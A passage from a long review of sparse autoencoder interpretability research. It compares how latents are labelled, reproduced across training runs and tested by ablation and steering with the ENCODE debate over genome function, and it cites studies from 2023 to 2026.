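The totals in the last two rows add up many separate dictionaries, and a concept can have its own latent at every layer it passes through. The widest single dictionary in *Qwen-Scope* has about 130,000 latents, so the 2024 dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet is still about 250 times as wide. Unlike ENCODE's coverage figures, these totals count overlapping entries separately, and they reflect the effort put into the dictionaries more than the number of features in the models.

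Other releases are harder to compare. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), Google's Gemma Scope 2 covers the whole Gemma 3 family, whose models range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (adjustable values). Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes an autoencoder for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire trained the autoencoder on 33 terabytes of activations from three billion tokens.

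In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) released dictionaries for three Qwen3 models that had been further trained to follow instructions. For attention components, they found that a dictionary of 65,000 latents recovered a model's performance less reliably than one of 16,000. They suggest this may be because the larger dictionary splits stable features into inconsistent fragments.

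None of these publications made a headline claim that a certain percentage of latents is functional, as ENCODE did for 80 percent of the genome. Their percentages measure how well a dictionary reconstructs activations, how much of the model's performance remains when the reconstructions replace the originals, how many latents are dead, or how well labels predict activity. The Qwen Team describes its latents as a "candidate vocabulary" for the information in a model's internal state, which is close to the language ENCODE adopted after 2012.

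The word "interpretable" invites confusion in this field. It means that a person or a language model can say when a latent is active, which is a weaker claim than saying that the model uses the latent. Researchers can also apply the word to more than they have measured. He and colleagues refer to millions of interpretable features in their title, but their main evaluation measures reconstruction and the model's performance, and is followed by a case study in which selected latents made the models refuse requests.

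### Dictionaries for genome models

Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on neural networks that process DNA, such as Evo 2, Borzoi and Nucleotide Transformer. They can't ask a language model what a set of DNA sequences has in common as easily as they can with English text, so they label latents by overlap with genome annotation, calling a latent that is active mostly inside known exons an exon latent. Such a label inherits the weaknesses of the annotation. As with disease variants, a match with a broad catalogue means little, and even a strong match with ENCODE's registry connects the latent only to a candidate regulatory element. *Hidden State Genomics*, a study from May 2026, trained autoencoders on all 24 layers of a Nucleotide Transformer model and compared the latents with reference maps of regulatory signals. The labels were inconsistent from layer to layer and "insufficient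 for causal interpretation". The researchers therefore altered latents directly, using DNA that does or does not bind the cancer drug cisplatin. Altering some latents could remove the signal that predicted binding, while altering others shifted the prediction only in combination.

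## 2025 and 2026: random networks, random dictionaries and repeated runs

A label score of 0.9 means little if the same procedure scores almost as high where there is nothing to find. Eddy wanted to run ENCODE's assays on random DNA for the same reason. Researchers can test sparse autoencoders against a random baseline in two ways. They can randomise the language model and train an ordinary dictionary on it, to see whether the latents depend on anything the model has learned. They can also keep the real model and randomise part of the dictionary, to see how much of the dictionary's score comes from training it.

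### Random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the language model. They cite as a precedent *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo and colleagues, which concerns maps of the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained dictionaries on five versions of the model:

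- the trained model
- a copy with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- a similar copy that keeps the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token where it enters and leaves the model
- the model as it was before training began
- a noise control, which is the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of a token's embedding every time the token occurs

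In the noise control a word enters the model as different numbers each time, so a latent has almost nothing consistent to respond to.

Heap and colleagues automatically labelled 100 latents from each dictionary and scored the labels by fuzzing. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the scores of the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The dictionaries also rebuilt the activations of random networks about as well as those of trained ones. The pattern was the same on smaller models when they changed the size and sparsity of the dictionaries or trained them on ten times as much text.

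A high average label score therefore doesn't show whether a dictionary has found anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming the dictionary has found nothing.

They did find a difference when they measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread grew from layer to layer, and some latents were active on many different tokens and still had good labels. In random networks most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. For example, one latent from the middle of a random network has the word "small" in all three of its strongest examples. Its label begins "Adjectives describing size", which is more abstract than those examples justify. The label can still score well, because "small" is an adjective of size and most other tokens are not.

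Bricken and colleagues had found a clearer difference between trained and random models in 2023, when they randomised their one-layer model. Many of the random model's latents responded to single tokens, such as "span" or "file". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary subsets of contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could make little sense of them. Label scores also differed between the two models.

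Heap and colleagues saw a similar gap in their smallest models, and it narrowed as the models grew. They suspect that dictionary size is responsible. Their main experiments used dictionaries 64 times as wide as the activations, so larger models got larger dictionaries, whose latents may be more specific and therefore easier to describe. If they are right, the random baseline rises with dictionary size and would be highest for dictionaries with millions of latents, where it also takes the most compute to measure.

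The replies also focused on the single-token latents. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that such latents are the easiest to label, because "activates on this token" is a simple hypothesis to test. Another was willing to bet that the latents of random networks are much worse than those of real networks. The thread's full title describes the criticism as "dead salmon news", a reference to a study in which a brain scan showed apparent activity in a dead fish.

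These replies explain the result but don't overturn it. People usually quote the average over 100 latents, which cannot distinguish a dictionary full of single words from one that also contains abstract concepts.

### What a random network preserves

A random network differs from random DNA in an important way, because it still processes real text. Suppose that an activation x is a sum of a few feature directions. If the columns of a matrix D hold all the directions, and a list z records how strongly each one is present, then

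x = D z.

Multiplying by a matrix of random weights, W, gives

W x = (W D) z.

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same, so the same few entries are active. A dictionary trained on the output can therefore find latents active on the same tokens as before, even though W is untrained.

Real networks also contain steps that are not simple multiplications. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with such a step and found that the output still looked sparse. Even pure noise looked sparser after passing through the network, so a random network may add some of the structure itself. They left open whether this or the sparsity already in the data explains more of their result.

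A random network that reads real text is comparable to the human genome shuffled within short windows, and the noise control is comparable to the genome shuffled over long distances. The random network is the better baseline, as local shuffling is for the genome, because the question is what training has added to a model. But the latents of a random network are not errors. The "small" latent correctly describes a regularity in the activations, which comes from the text rather than from anything the model has learned to do with it.

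Label scores should separate trained from random networks more easily when the input doesn't already contain the concepts in sparse form. Heap and colleagues cite a study of models trained on chess games, in which dictionaries extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that this is because a rare idea in language often has its own rare word, such as "serendipitous", while a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces, need not appear as a rare symbol in the record of a game.

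### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and tested the dictionary. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so they began with artificial activations built from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation from about 20 of them. Then they trained four current sparse autoencoder designs, each with exactly 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, to match how the data was made.

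In the more realistic version of the test, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps only the k largest latents, recovered 43 percent. In an easier version, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent. One of the other designs recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, although it explained about 67 percent of the variance. The easier problem was therefore solvable, but a dictionary could fail to solve it and still reconstruct the data fairly well.

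The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike the concepts in real text. TopK again recovered features best on an artificial benchmark with correlated features, but had no such advantage on real activations.

For the real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and of Meta's Llama 3 8B. They compared ordinary dictionaries with three partly random ones:

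- With a frozen decoder, each latent keeps a random direction throughout, and training adjusts only when the latent is active.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or more. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only its threshold and its direction.

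The table gives results for one design at one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The concept test measures how well the single best latent identifies a topic, language or sentiment; guessing scores 0.5. In the editing test, researchers transfer latents from one word to another, say from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A perfect edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Concept test | Editing test |
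|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the main comparison, the partly random dictionary scored 0.73 on editing, against 0.72 for the trained one, and 0.87 on interpretability (the label score), against 0.90. Half of the passages in the label test activate the latent, so guessing would score 0.5. The partly random dictionary therefore achieved about 93 percent of the trained one's improvement over guessing (0.37 of 0.40).

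### Do random dictionaries really match trained ones?

On editing, only the soft-frozen dictionary scores close to the trained one. The two fully frozen dictionaries score well below it in the table, and the headline figures use the best baseline for each measure. Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests with three training runs per dictionary. Fully trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, in 21 of 30 on the concept test and in 20 of 30 on editing. With so few runs, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two dictionaries perform equally well. Trained dictionaries are usually better, though often by less than one would hope.

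A soft-frozen decoder also has considerable room to learn. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted distance of any random starting point is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out a close match, but not a useful one. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and f a true feature perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The direction

v = 0.8 r + 0.6 f

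has a cosine similarity of exactly 0.8 with r, so the rule allows it, and it has a similarity of 0.6 with f. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore turn a soft-frozen latent a long way towards a real feature.

Their own results suggest that it does. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 with a feature, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. When the directions could not move at all, the score was 0.56. Much of the score seems to depend on fairly small movements.

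A separate problem with the label scores is that the encoder alone determines when a latent is active. Both dictionaries with random decoders have trained encoders, so a good label score for them shows that an encoder can learn to respond to recognisable things, whatever the latent's direction. The frozen encoder is the fairer baseline for these scores. Only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7, whereas the trained dictionary averaged 0.90, so label scores do seem to distinguish learned responses from random ones.

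The concept test is the most vulnerable of the three because it picks the best of 73,728 latents for each concept. Korznikov and colleagues note that some latents in a dictionary of that size will match a concept by chance. The dead salmon study showed the same problem in brain scans, which test thousands of locations at once. A dictionary with entirely random directions scored 0.69 on the concept test, against 0.72 for the trained one.

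Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone who proposes a new design also train the three frozen versions and compare them all on each measure. This is sensible, because beating all three by a large margin would be much better evidence of learned features than a high score alone.

### Different starting points

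Researchers can also train a sparse autoencoder twice on the same activations, starting from different random weights, and compare the results. ENCODE's rule was to discard elements that didn't reappear in a repeated experiment, and a similar rule would discard many latents.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. They matched the latents in each pair of dictionaries one to one, to make the matches as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both had a similarity of at least 0.7 to those of the same partner. By this measure, 42 percent of latents were shared for a dictionary of about 33,000 latents on Pythia 160M, and 30 percent for one of 131,000 latents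 on Llama 3 8B.

Two random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions almost never reach a similarity of 0.7, so even 30 percent is far above chance. Both dictionaries captured something in the activations, but each lacked much of what the other captured. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries instead of two, about 35 percent of the latents in any one of them still appeared in none of the other eight.

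These unshared latents had lower label scores on average, but many scored well, so labels do not reliably identify them. One latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 0.865, although its similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training, and it was higher for older designs that penalise activity than for TopK. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features "truly used" by the model.

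In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, to see what kind of latent fails to reappear across runs. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, but few latents were near that average, since many appeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. Labels mentioned substrings for 39 percent of unstable latents and 11 percent of stable ones. The labels of stable latents more often described phrases or broader meanings.

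Gerasimov and colleagues also compared the effects of removing stable and unstable latents. They removed four times as many unstable ones to compensate for their lower activity, but removing the stable ones still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. Repeatability is therefore some evidence that a latent matters to the model, just as ENCODE's bound motifs were more constrained on average than unbound ones.

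A latent that doesn't reappear in another run isn't necessarily meaningless either. The unstable latents of different runs pointed in different directions but occupied much the same region of the space, just as two correct maps of one field can have grids at different angles. Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the instability arises because several sets of directions describe such a region equally well. If so, the region is a property of the model, though the particular latents found in it depend on the training run.

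Perfect repeatability would not show that the model uses a latent. The random DNA that researchers put into yeast gave almost the same RNA levels in every experiment, although natural selection had not shaped it. A dictionary trained on a random network might also pass a repeatability test, because the single words it responds to are the same in every run.

Two dictionaries can get similar scores on the usual benchmarks while having few individual latents in common, so these benchmarks are a poor guide to whether latents have settled. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, and several other scores were as good or better. Yet for one design on Gemma 2 2B,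 only 2 percent of the latents closely matched a latent in the reference, rising to 29 percent at 50 million tokens.

### Different sizes

Templeton and colleagues had seen one San Francisco latent become eleven in a larger dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that larger dictionaries don't only divide latents more finely, so researchers can't treat dictionary size as just a choice of resolution.

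They added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction. If it improved, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the combined dictionary was representing the same thing twice. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Small dictionaries therefore miss some features entirely, as well as representing others more coarsely.

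Large dictionaries have the opposite fault, because some of their latents represent combinations of simpler features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each coloured shape, with only one active at a time. Training favours few active latents, so it tends to produce the nine combinations instead of the six basic features.

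Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The second autoencoder explained about 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition was partial. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size yields a unique, complete and indivisible set of features, and advised researchers to choose the size that suits their task.

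Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the idea of basic features in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few directions from one fixed list, and prove that under certain conditions no other list of the same size and sparsity can produce the same activations. A smaller dictionary should then recover the most common features on the list, and larger dictionaries should keep those and add rarer ones.

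In their informal argument, someone sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins one word for both. To describe a tree elsewhere, that person would need another word meaning "without the sidewalk", so separate words for tree and sidewalk are more economical. Whether this argument or the coloured shapes example applies depends on how many latents may be active at once. If only one may be active, training favours latents for combinations. Peng and colleagues say their result requires an appropriate choice of sparsity, but nobody knows the right number of active latents for a real model.

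They tested the theory on two embedding models, which convert a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70 percent of the latents in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their latents. Some broad latents vanished at intermediate dictionary sizes and returned at larger ones, as the theory predicted.

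This is good evidence that dictionaries share a stable core, and it fits the finding that common latents are the ones that reappear. But 70 percent of 4,096 latents is about 2,900, or around 2 percent of the number in the largest dictionary. The theorem also applies only to dictionaries whose error is within a fixed factor of the lowest possible, which training may not achieve. Three of Korznikov's four designs failed to recover most of the artificial features even at the correct sparsity, although those they did recover were the most common, as the theory predicts.

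Rare latents are the main reason to build large dictionaries, but they may be unreliable even within a single dictionary. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, reworded passages without changing their meaning and checked whether each latent active on the original stayed active. In TopK dictionaries for GPT-2, common latents nearly always stayed active. Rare latents did so about 65 percent of the time when 32 latents could be active at once, and 50 percent of the time when 128 could.

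Raising that limit improved reconstruction, the usual measure of quality, but made latents less stable under rewording. Many rare latents are barely among the k largest, so a small change of wording drops them out. Huang and colleagues added a training objective that keeps these latents above their nearest competitors, which raised the rate for rare latents by about 9 percentage points. Some of the remaining losses may be correct behaviour, since a latent that responds to a particular word should switch off when the word disappears.

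## 2024 to 2026: whether labelled latents affect the model's output

Even if a latent has an accurate label, reappears in every training run and stays active when someone rewords the text, the language model may not use it. To find out, researchers have to change the latent and see whether the output changes. The conclusions they can draw depend on what function means in a trained network, where both accounts of function from the ENCODE dispute have counterparts.

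### Two readings of function in a network

In the causal-role sense, a latent has a function if its direction contributes to something the model can do. Researchers have to specify which ability they mean, because a latent for French text may matter a great deal for translation and not at all for arithmetic.

A feature would have a selected effect if training built it up or kept it because that effect lowered the loss, the model's penalty for poor predictions. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra criticises methods that examine the finished model but ignore how it developed. The essay opens with an old European belief that a bird raising a cuckoo's chick was showing hospitality to an honoured guest. Darwin's work on brood parasites later suggested that the bird was being tricked. Saphra grants that training is not literally evolution, but argues that without the history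 of training it is hard to tell a "pleasing story" from a useful analysis.

Checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, preserve some of that history. A researcher could look for a feature's direction in successive checkpoints and remove it from each, to see when the model began to depend on it and whether the loss fell then. A stricter test would suppress the direction and resume training. If training rebuilt it, that would be evidence that the loss maintains the feature, much as evolutionary constraint is evidence that selection maintains a stretch of DNA. Some features that have effects would probably still fail such tests, because the same weights are used for many tasks and a change that helps with one can have by-products elsewhere.

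Biologists can rarely measure how much a stretch of human DNA adds to reproductive success, but anyone with a neural network's weights can remove a direction and recompute the loss. If the loss on ordinary text rises, the direction does something that training would favour now, however it arose. The experiments below all use finished models, so they provide evidence about the causal roles of directions but not about how they arose.

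### How ablation and steering work

Ablation removes one latent's contribution and leaves everything else in place:

1. Run the model on a text up to the layer where the dictionary applies, and record the activations x at each token.
2. Use the encoder to compute the latent's strength f at each token.
3. Subtract the latent's strength times its direction d. Keep the rest of x, including the part that the dictionary cannot rebuild.
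4. Run the remaining layers on the changed activations and compare the output with the original.

In symbols, x′ = x − f d. A variant sets the latent to its average strength instead of zero. Researchers often measure the change in a logit, the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities.

Steering adds the direction instead, x′ = x + c d, where the researcher chooses c. It works even on texts where the latent is inactive. In the best-known example, Templeton's group steered Claude 3 Sonnet towards responses about the Golden Gate Bridge.

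Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, illustrate why ablation is useful. Gemma 2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method ranked the latents by how their activity related to the model's answers across many prompts. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that latent had been lowering the probability of the right answer. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, but the general pattern was similar.

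Both interventions can mislead, partly because they can push activations into states that no real text produces, where the model's behaviour is poor evidence of how it normally works. Guo and colleagues found that a prediction based on small changes still held when they steered as strongly as a latent's highest observed activation, but failed for most latents at five times that strength. They also report that almost all of a typical steering edit lay outside the variation among their prompts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they compared each edit with at most eleven prompts, whose variation spans at most ten dimensions. Almost any direction in a space of thousands of dimensions would lie mostly outside those ten.

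Ablation can also understate a latent's importance, because other parts of the model may compensate. *Many Are My Names* (2026) explains that a model attends to the same information at several tokens, so it can re-derive at one token what a researcher has removed at another. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), three latents were individually replaceable but jointly necessary for one of the model's abilities, so testing them one at a time would have made all three look unnecessary. Biologists who silence enhancers have the same problem when a second enhancer compensates for the first.

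Steering has the opposite weakness, because it can change the output using a vector the model never produces. For example, a researcher could calculate from a model's final layer which direction most raises the logit of "hair", add that direction, and get text about hair. This would show only that the model responds to the vector. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) demonstrates the problem in a toy network that squeezes 32 known features into eight dimensions. Some pairs of features point in exactly opposite directions. The usual matching procedure ignores sign, so it can match a feature to the latent that responds to its opposite. That latent is never active when the feature is present, so ablating it then has exactly zero effect. Yet steering along the latent's direction, with the sign reversed, controls the feature very precisely.

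In Bal's test, the latents for 2 of 22 matched features were inert in this sense in a well-trained dictionary, compared with 17 of 22 in a poorly trained one. A small check on GPT-2 found one inert latent among seven. Showing convincingly that a latent affects the model's output therefore requires ablating it as well as steering it at strengths the model reaches by itself.

### Responding to a concept and producing it

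Most labels describe the texts that activate a latent, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that such labels are in principle independent of any influence on behaviour. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often the two go together. For each latent they first calculated the 20 tokens that its direction most directly promotes at the output. They then gave it two scores:

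- The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activating tokens that are among those 20.
- The output score is the rise in the probability of the best-placed of the 20, adjusted for its rank, when the researchers strongly amplify the latent on a neutral prompt such as "In my experience,".

One study sampled 100 latents at random from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 in all. Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero, while the last third showed the reverse.

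A latent for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". A latent that promotes "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced fluent sentences about a girl's messy hair.

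About 60 percent of the sampled latents had an output score below 0.01. These latents may still affect the model, because the score measures only the tokens a latent promotes directly. A latent in an early layer may strongly affect later layers without promoting any token itself. A low score is therefore good evidence that a latent is poorly suited to steering, but only weak evidence that it has no effect on the model.

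Some latents can be understood only by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes the model write words associated with reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, therefore wrote labels from the tokens that a latent promotes and compared them with ordinary labels. To test how well a label described the output, they steered the model with the latent and with two random latents, then asked a language model which of the three sets of texts matched the label.

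Labels based on activating texts predicted latents' activity better than labels based on promoted tokens, but the latter usually did better on the steering test. Combining both kinds of information worked best. The best labels scored only about 66 percent on the steering test for latents from the activations that layers pass to one another, and 45 to 50 percent for latents from the outputs of the layers of neurons. If the judge either recognised the right texts or guessed, it recognised them for about half of the latents in the first group and about a sixth to a quarter in the second.

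Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 latents that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 latents and clearly unrelated for 13. For the other 46, one label was broader than the other or the two described different parts of the same idea. For example, one latent responds to text about business competition and promotes the idea of war in the model's output, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war".

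A label based on steering may still be incomplete. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* describes a latent labelled as an AI's disclaimer about itself. When the researchers varied the steering strength, steering with that latent also produced a second kind of coherent text.

### Latents against simpler methods

If latents are the units a model works with, they should be good tools for controlling and reading it. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, compares ways of making a model write about a given concept. Its score combines how well the text expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the instruction. Arad and colleagues reran the sparse autoencoder part of the benchmark on Gemma 2 9B, with and without the latents that had low output scores. The table compares their results with those Wu's group reported.

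| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, a light form of extra training | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction learned from examples of the concept | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Latents, as Wu's group reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
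| Latents, rerun with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Choosing latents by their effects made them competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, but that compares their filtered result with the earlier benchmark. Their filtered scores were 1.9 times as high as their own unfiltered scores at one layer and 1.2 times as high at the other. The filter discards concepts whose latents steer badly, so the filtered average seems to cover an easier set. Asking the model for the concept scored about twice as high as the best latents.

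The baseline for reading information from a model is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. Probes raised the same problem years before sparse autoencoders did. As Guo and colleagues recount, Hewitt and Liang (2019) distinguished what a representation contains from what the probe itself learns, and Elazar and colleagues (2021) and Belinkov (2022) asked whether the model uses what a probe can find. Guo and colleagues show how information can be present but unused with a minimal example of two activations that always have the same value, where the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first predicts the output perfectly, but changing the first has no effect on the output.

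Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) used probing to compare latents with a plain classifier trained directly on the activations. Korznikov and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that sparse autoencoders generalise poorly, and they cite Google DeepMind's negative results of 2025, by Smith and colleagues, as evidence that sparse autoencoders underperform on practical tasks. These results are not very surprising, because latents can't contain more information than the activations they come from, and the dictionary loses some of it. A classifier with enough labelled examples should therefore do at least as well without latents. Latents may still help when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for.

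These comparisons measure how useful latents are to people, not whether the model uses them. A latent could work poorly for steering and still carry information that the model needs.

### How many latents matter

The largest count comes from Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*. They studied latents tied to a single word, so that they knew exactly which output to check. In 178 of 208 layers across six models, ablating one of these latents lowered the logit of its word significantly more than ablating a random latent of similar strength did.

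That result concerns averages over many latents, and the effects on individual latents were often small. Cho and colleagues counted a latent's word as damaged if its logit changed by more than 0.1, a change of about 10 percent in the word's odds. The share of latents with a damaged word was 58 percent for numbers, 38 percent for function words such as "the", 13 percent for proper names and ordinary nouns, and 9 percent for abbreviations. Weighting these groups by size gives about 15 percent of some 18,400 latents. Ablations in late layers damaged the output much more, whereas those in early layers disrupted the layers that followed. This fits the pattern of Arad's input and output scores.

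The answer also depends on the measure and the dictionary. In dictionaries for Llama models, 70 percent of 2,872 latents passed the same threshold of 0.1. But in a readout taken at the layer of the ablation, 96 to 98 percent of the words kept roughly their previous rank, which Cho and colleagues attribute to other latents carrying the same information. For two Gemma 2 models, 62 to 71 percent of the words kept roughly their previous rank. The tested latents are also the simplest in a dictionary and a small fraction of it, so these percentages cannot be generalized to the rest.

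More abstract latents have given mixed results. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two small Gemma 3 models. They discarded latents that merely tracked the format of the prompt or the letter of the answer. Changing the remaining ones moved the model's preference between answers more than changing random active latents did. But these latents predicted errors without being the mechanism that caused them, since the model rarely switched to the right answer and the direction of the effect was unstable when the researchers reordered the options or reworded the prompt.

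*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) reports a similar gap when AI agents do the research. Several agents found latents that separated texts with a concept from texts without it almost perfectly, but very few of those latents steered the model's output reliably. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered with 300 latents in each of four models and measured how consistent each effect was across texts and how much it disturbed other latents. Statistics computed beforehand, such as how close a latent's direction is to those of its neighbours, partly predicted both. Choosing latents by these statistics improved both measures on new texts in only one of the four models.

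The strongest positive case comes from *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), which studies how Llama 3.3 70B sometimes corrects an answer that steering has pushed off course. Ablating a set of latents associated with self-correction greatly reduced these attempts. Ablating three random sets of 26 latents with matching activity, using the same prompts and random seeds, did not. Removing the chosen latents together prevented the others in the set from compensating for the loss of any one, and the control rules out general damage from removing active latents.

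In another good case, the inputs that activate latents match the latents' effects on the model's output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) tests a driving model by adding a stop sign or a pedestrian to its camera images, or by turning a green light red. The latents that responded to these edits also tended to increase braking when the researchers amplified them. These were among the most responsive latents for each edit, so the result shows that such latents exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

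### Why a missing test is harder to excuse

Silencing thousands of enhancers takes a large experiment on living cells, and the repressor may fail at some of them. In a neural network, an ablation removes exactly the chosen amount of a latent at a chosen token, and repeating it on the same input gives the same result apart from rounding differences. The researcher also knows every weight through which the effect passes.

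The scale is still large. Ablating 12 million latents on 100 texts each would mean 1.2 billion runs, too many for a big commercial model. But researchers can estimate the effects much more cheaply. A network can compute its gradient g, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes, in a single backward pass. The estimated effect of adding a small amount c of a latent's direction d is then

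c × (d · g),

where d · g multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. One gradient serves every latent in the dictionary, since only d changes.

Guo and colleagues tested this gradient estimate on 756 combinations of a latent and a task. It correctly predicted whether ablation would raise or lower the output in 91 to 97 percent of the cases where ablation had any effect. A probe's predictions were right in 17 to 35 percent, partly because the probe read only the final token and many latents are never active there. In 28 comparisons of candidate latents, the gradient estimate identified the one with the largest steering effect 16 times, and ranking by activity identified it 3 times. The estimate is unreliable for large changes, but it would let a developer publish an approximate effect next to every label.

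A null result still applies only to the texts that researchers tried, just as the result of a silencing experiment applies only to the cells tested. For example, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested 1,850 latents that had been inactive throughout a large sample of text, and activated 576 of them with inputs built from the tokens those latents promote.

Even an exact intervention leaves open where to measure. A latent is usually active at many tokens, and researchers tend to ablate it where it is strongest. For *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), Noël trained six dictionaries from the same starting weights, so that each latent had a counterpart in the others. In one of the models, any two dictionaries placed a latent's strongest activation on the same token only 14 percent of the time. Differences between dictionaries in a latent's measured effect accounted for 7.6 percent of the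 variance in that model. This fell to about zero when Noël measured them all at the same tokens, a fix that takes one line of code. An earlier version of the paper had concluded that causal importance is not a property of a latent, but Noël withdrew that conclusion.

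## 2022 to 2026: circuits and attribution graphs

Removing one latent shows whether it affects an output, but most behaviours depend on many parts of a model working together. To explain a behaviour, researchers look for the circuit that carries it out. Proposing a circuit means claiming that each of its parts has a particular role and that the rest of the model contributes little. This is a claim about causal-role function. Unlike ENCODE's 2012 definition, it specifies both the system and the capacity, as Cummins required.

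### The indirect-object circuit

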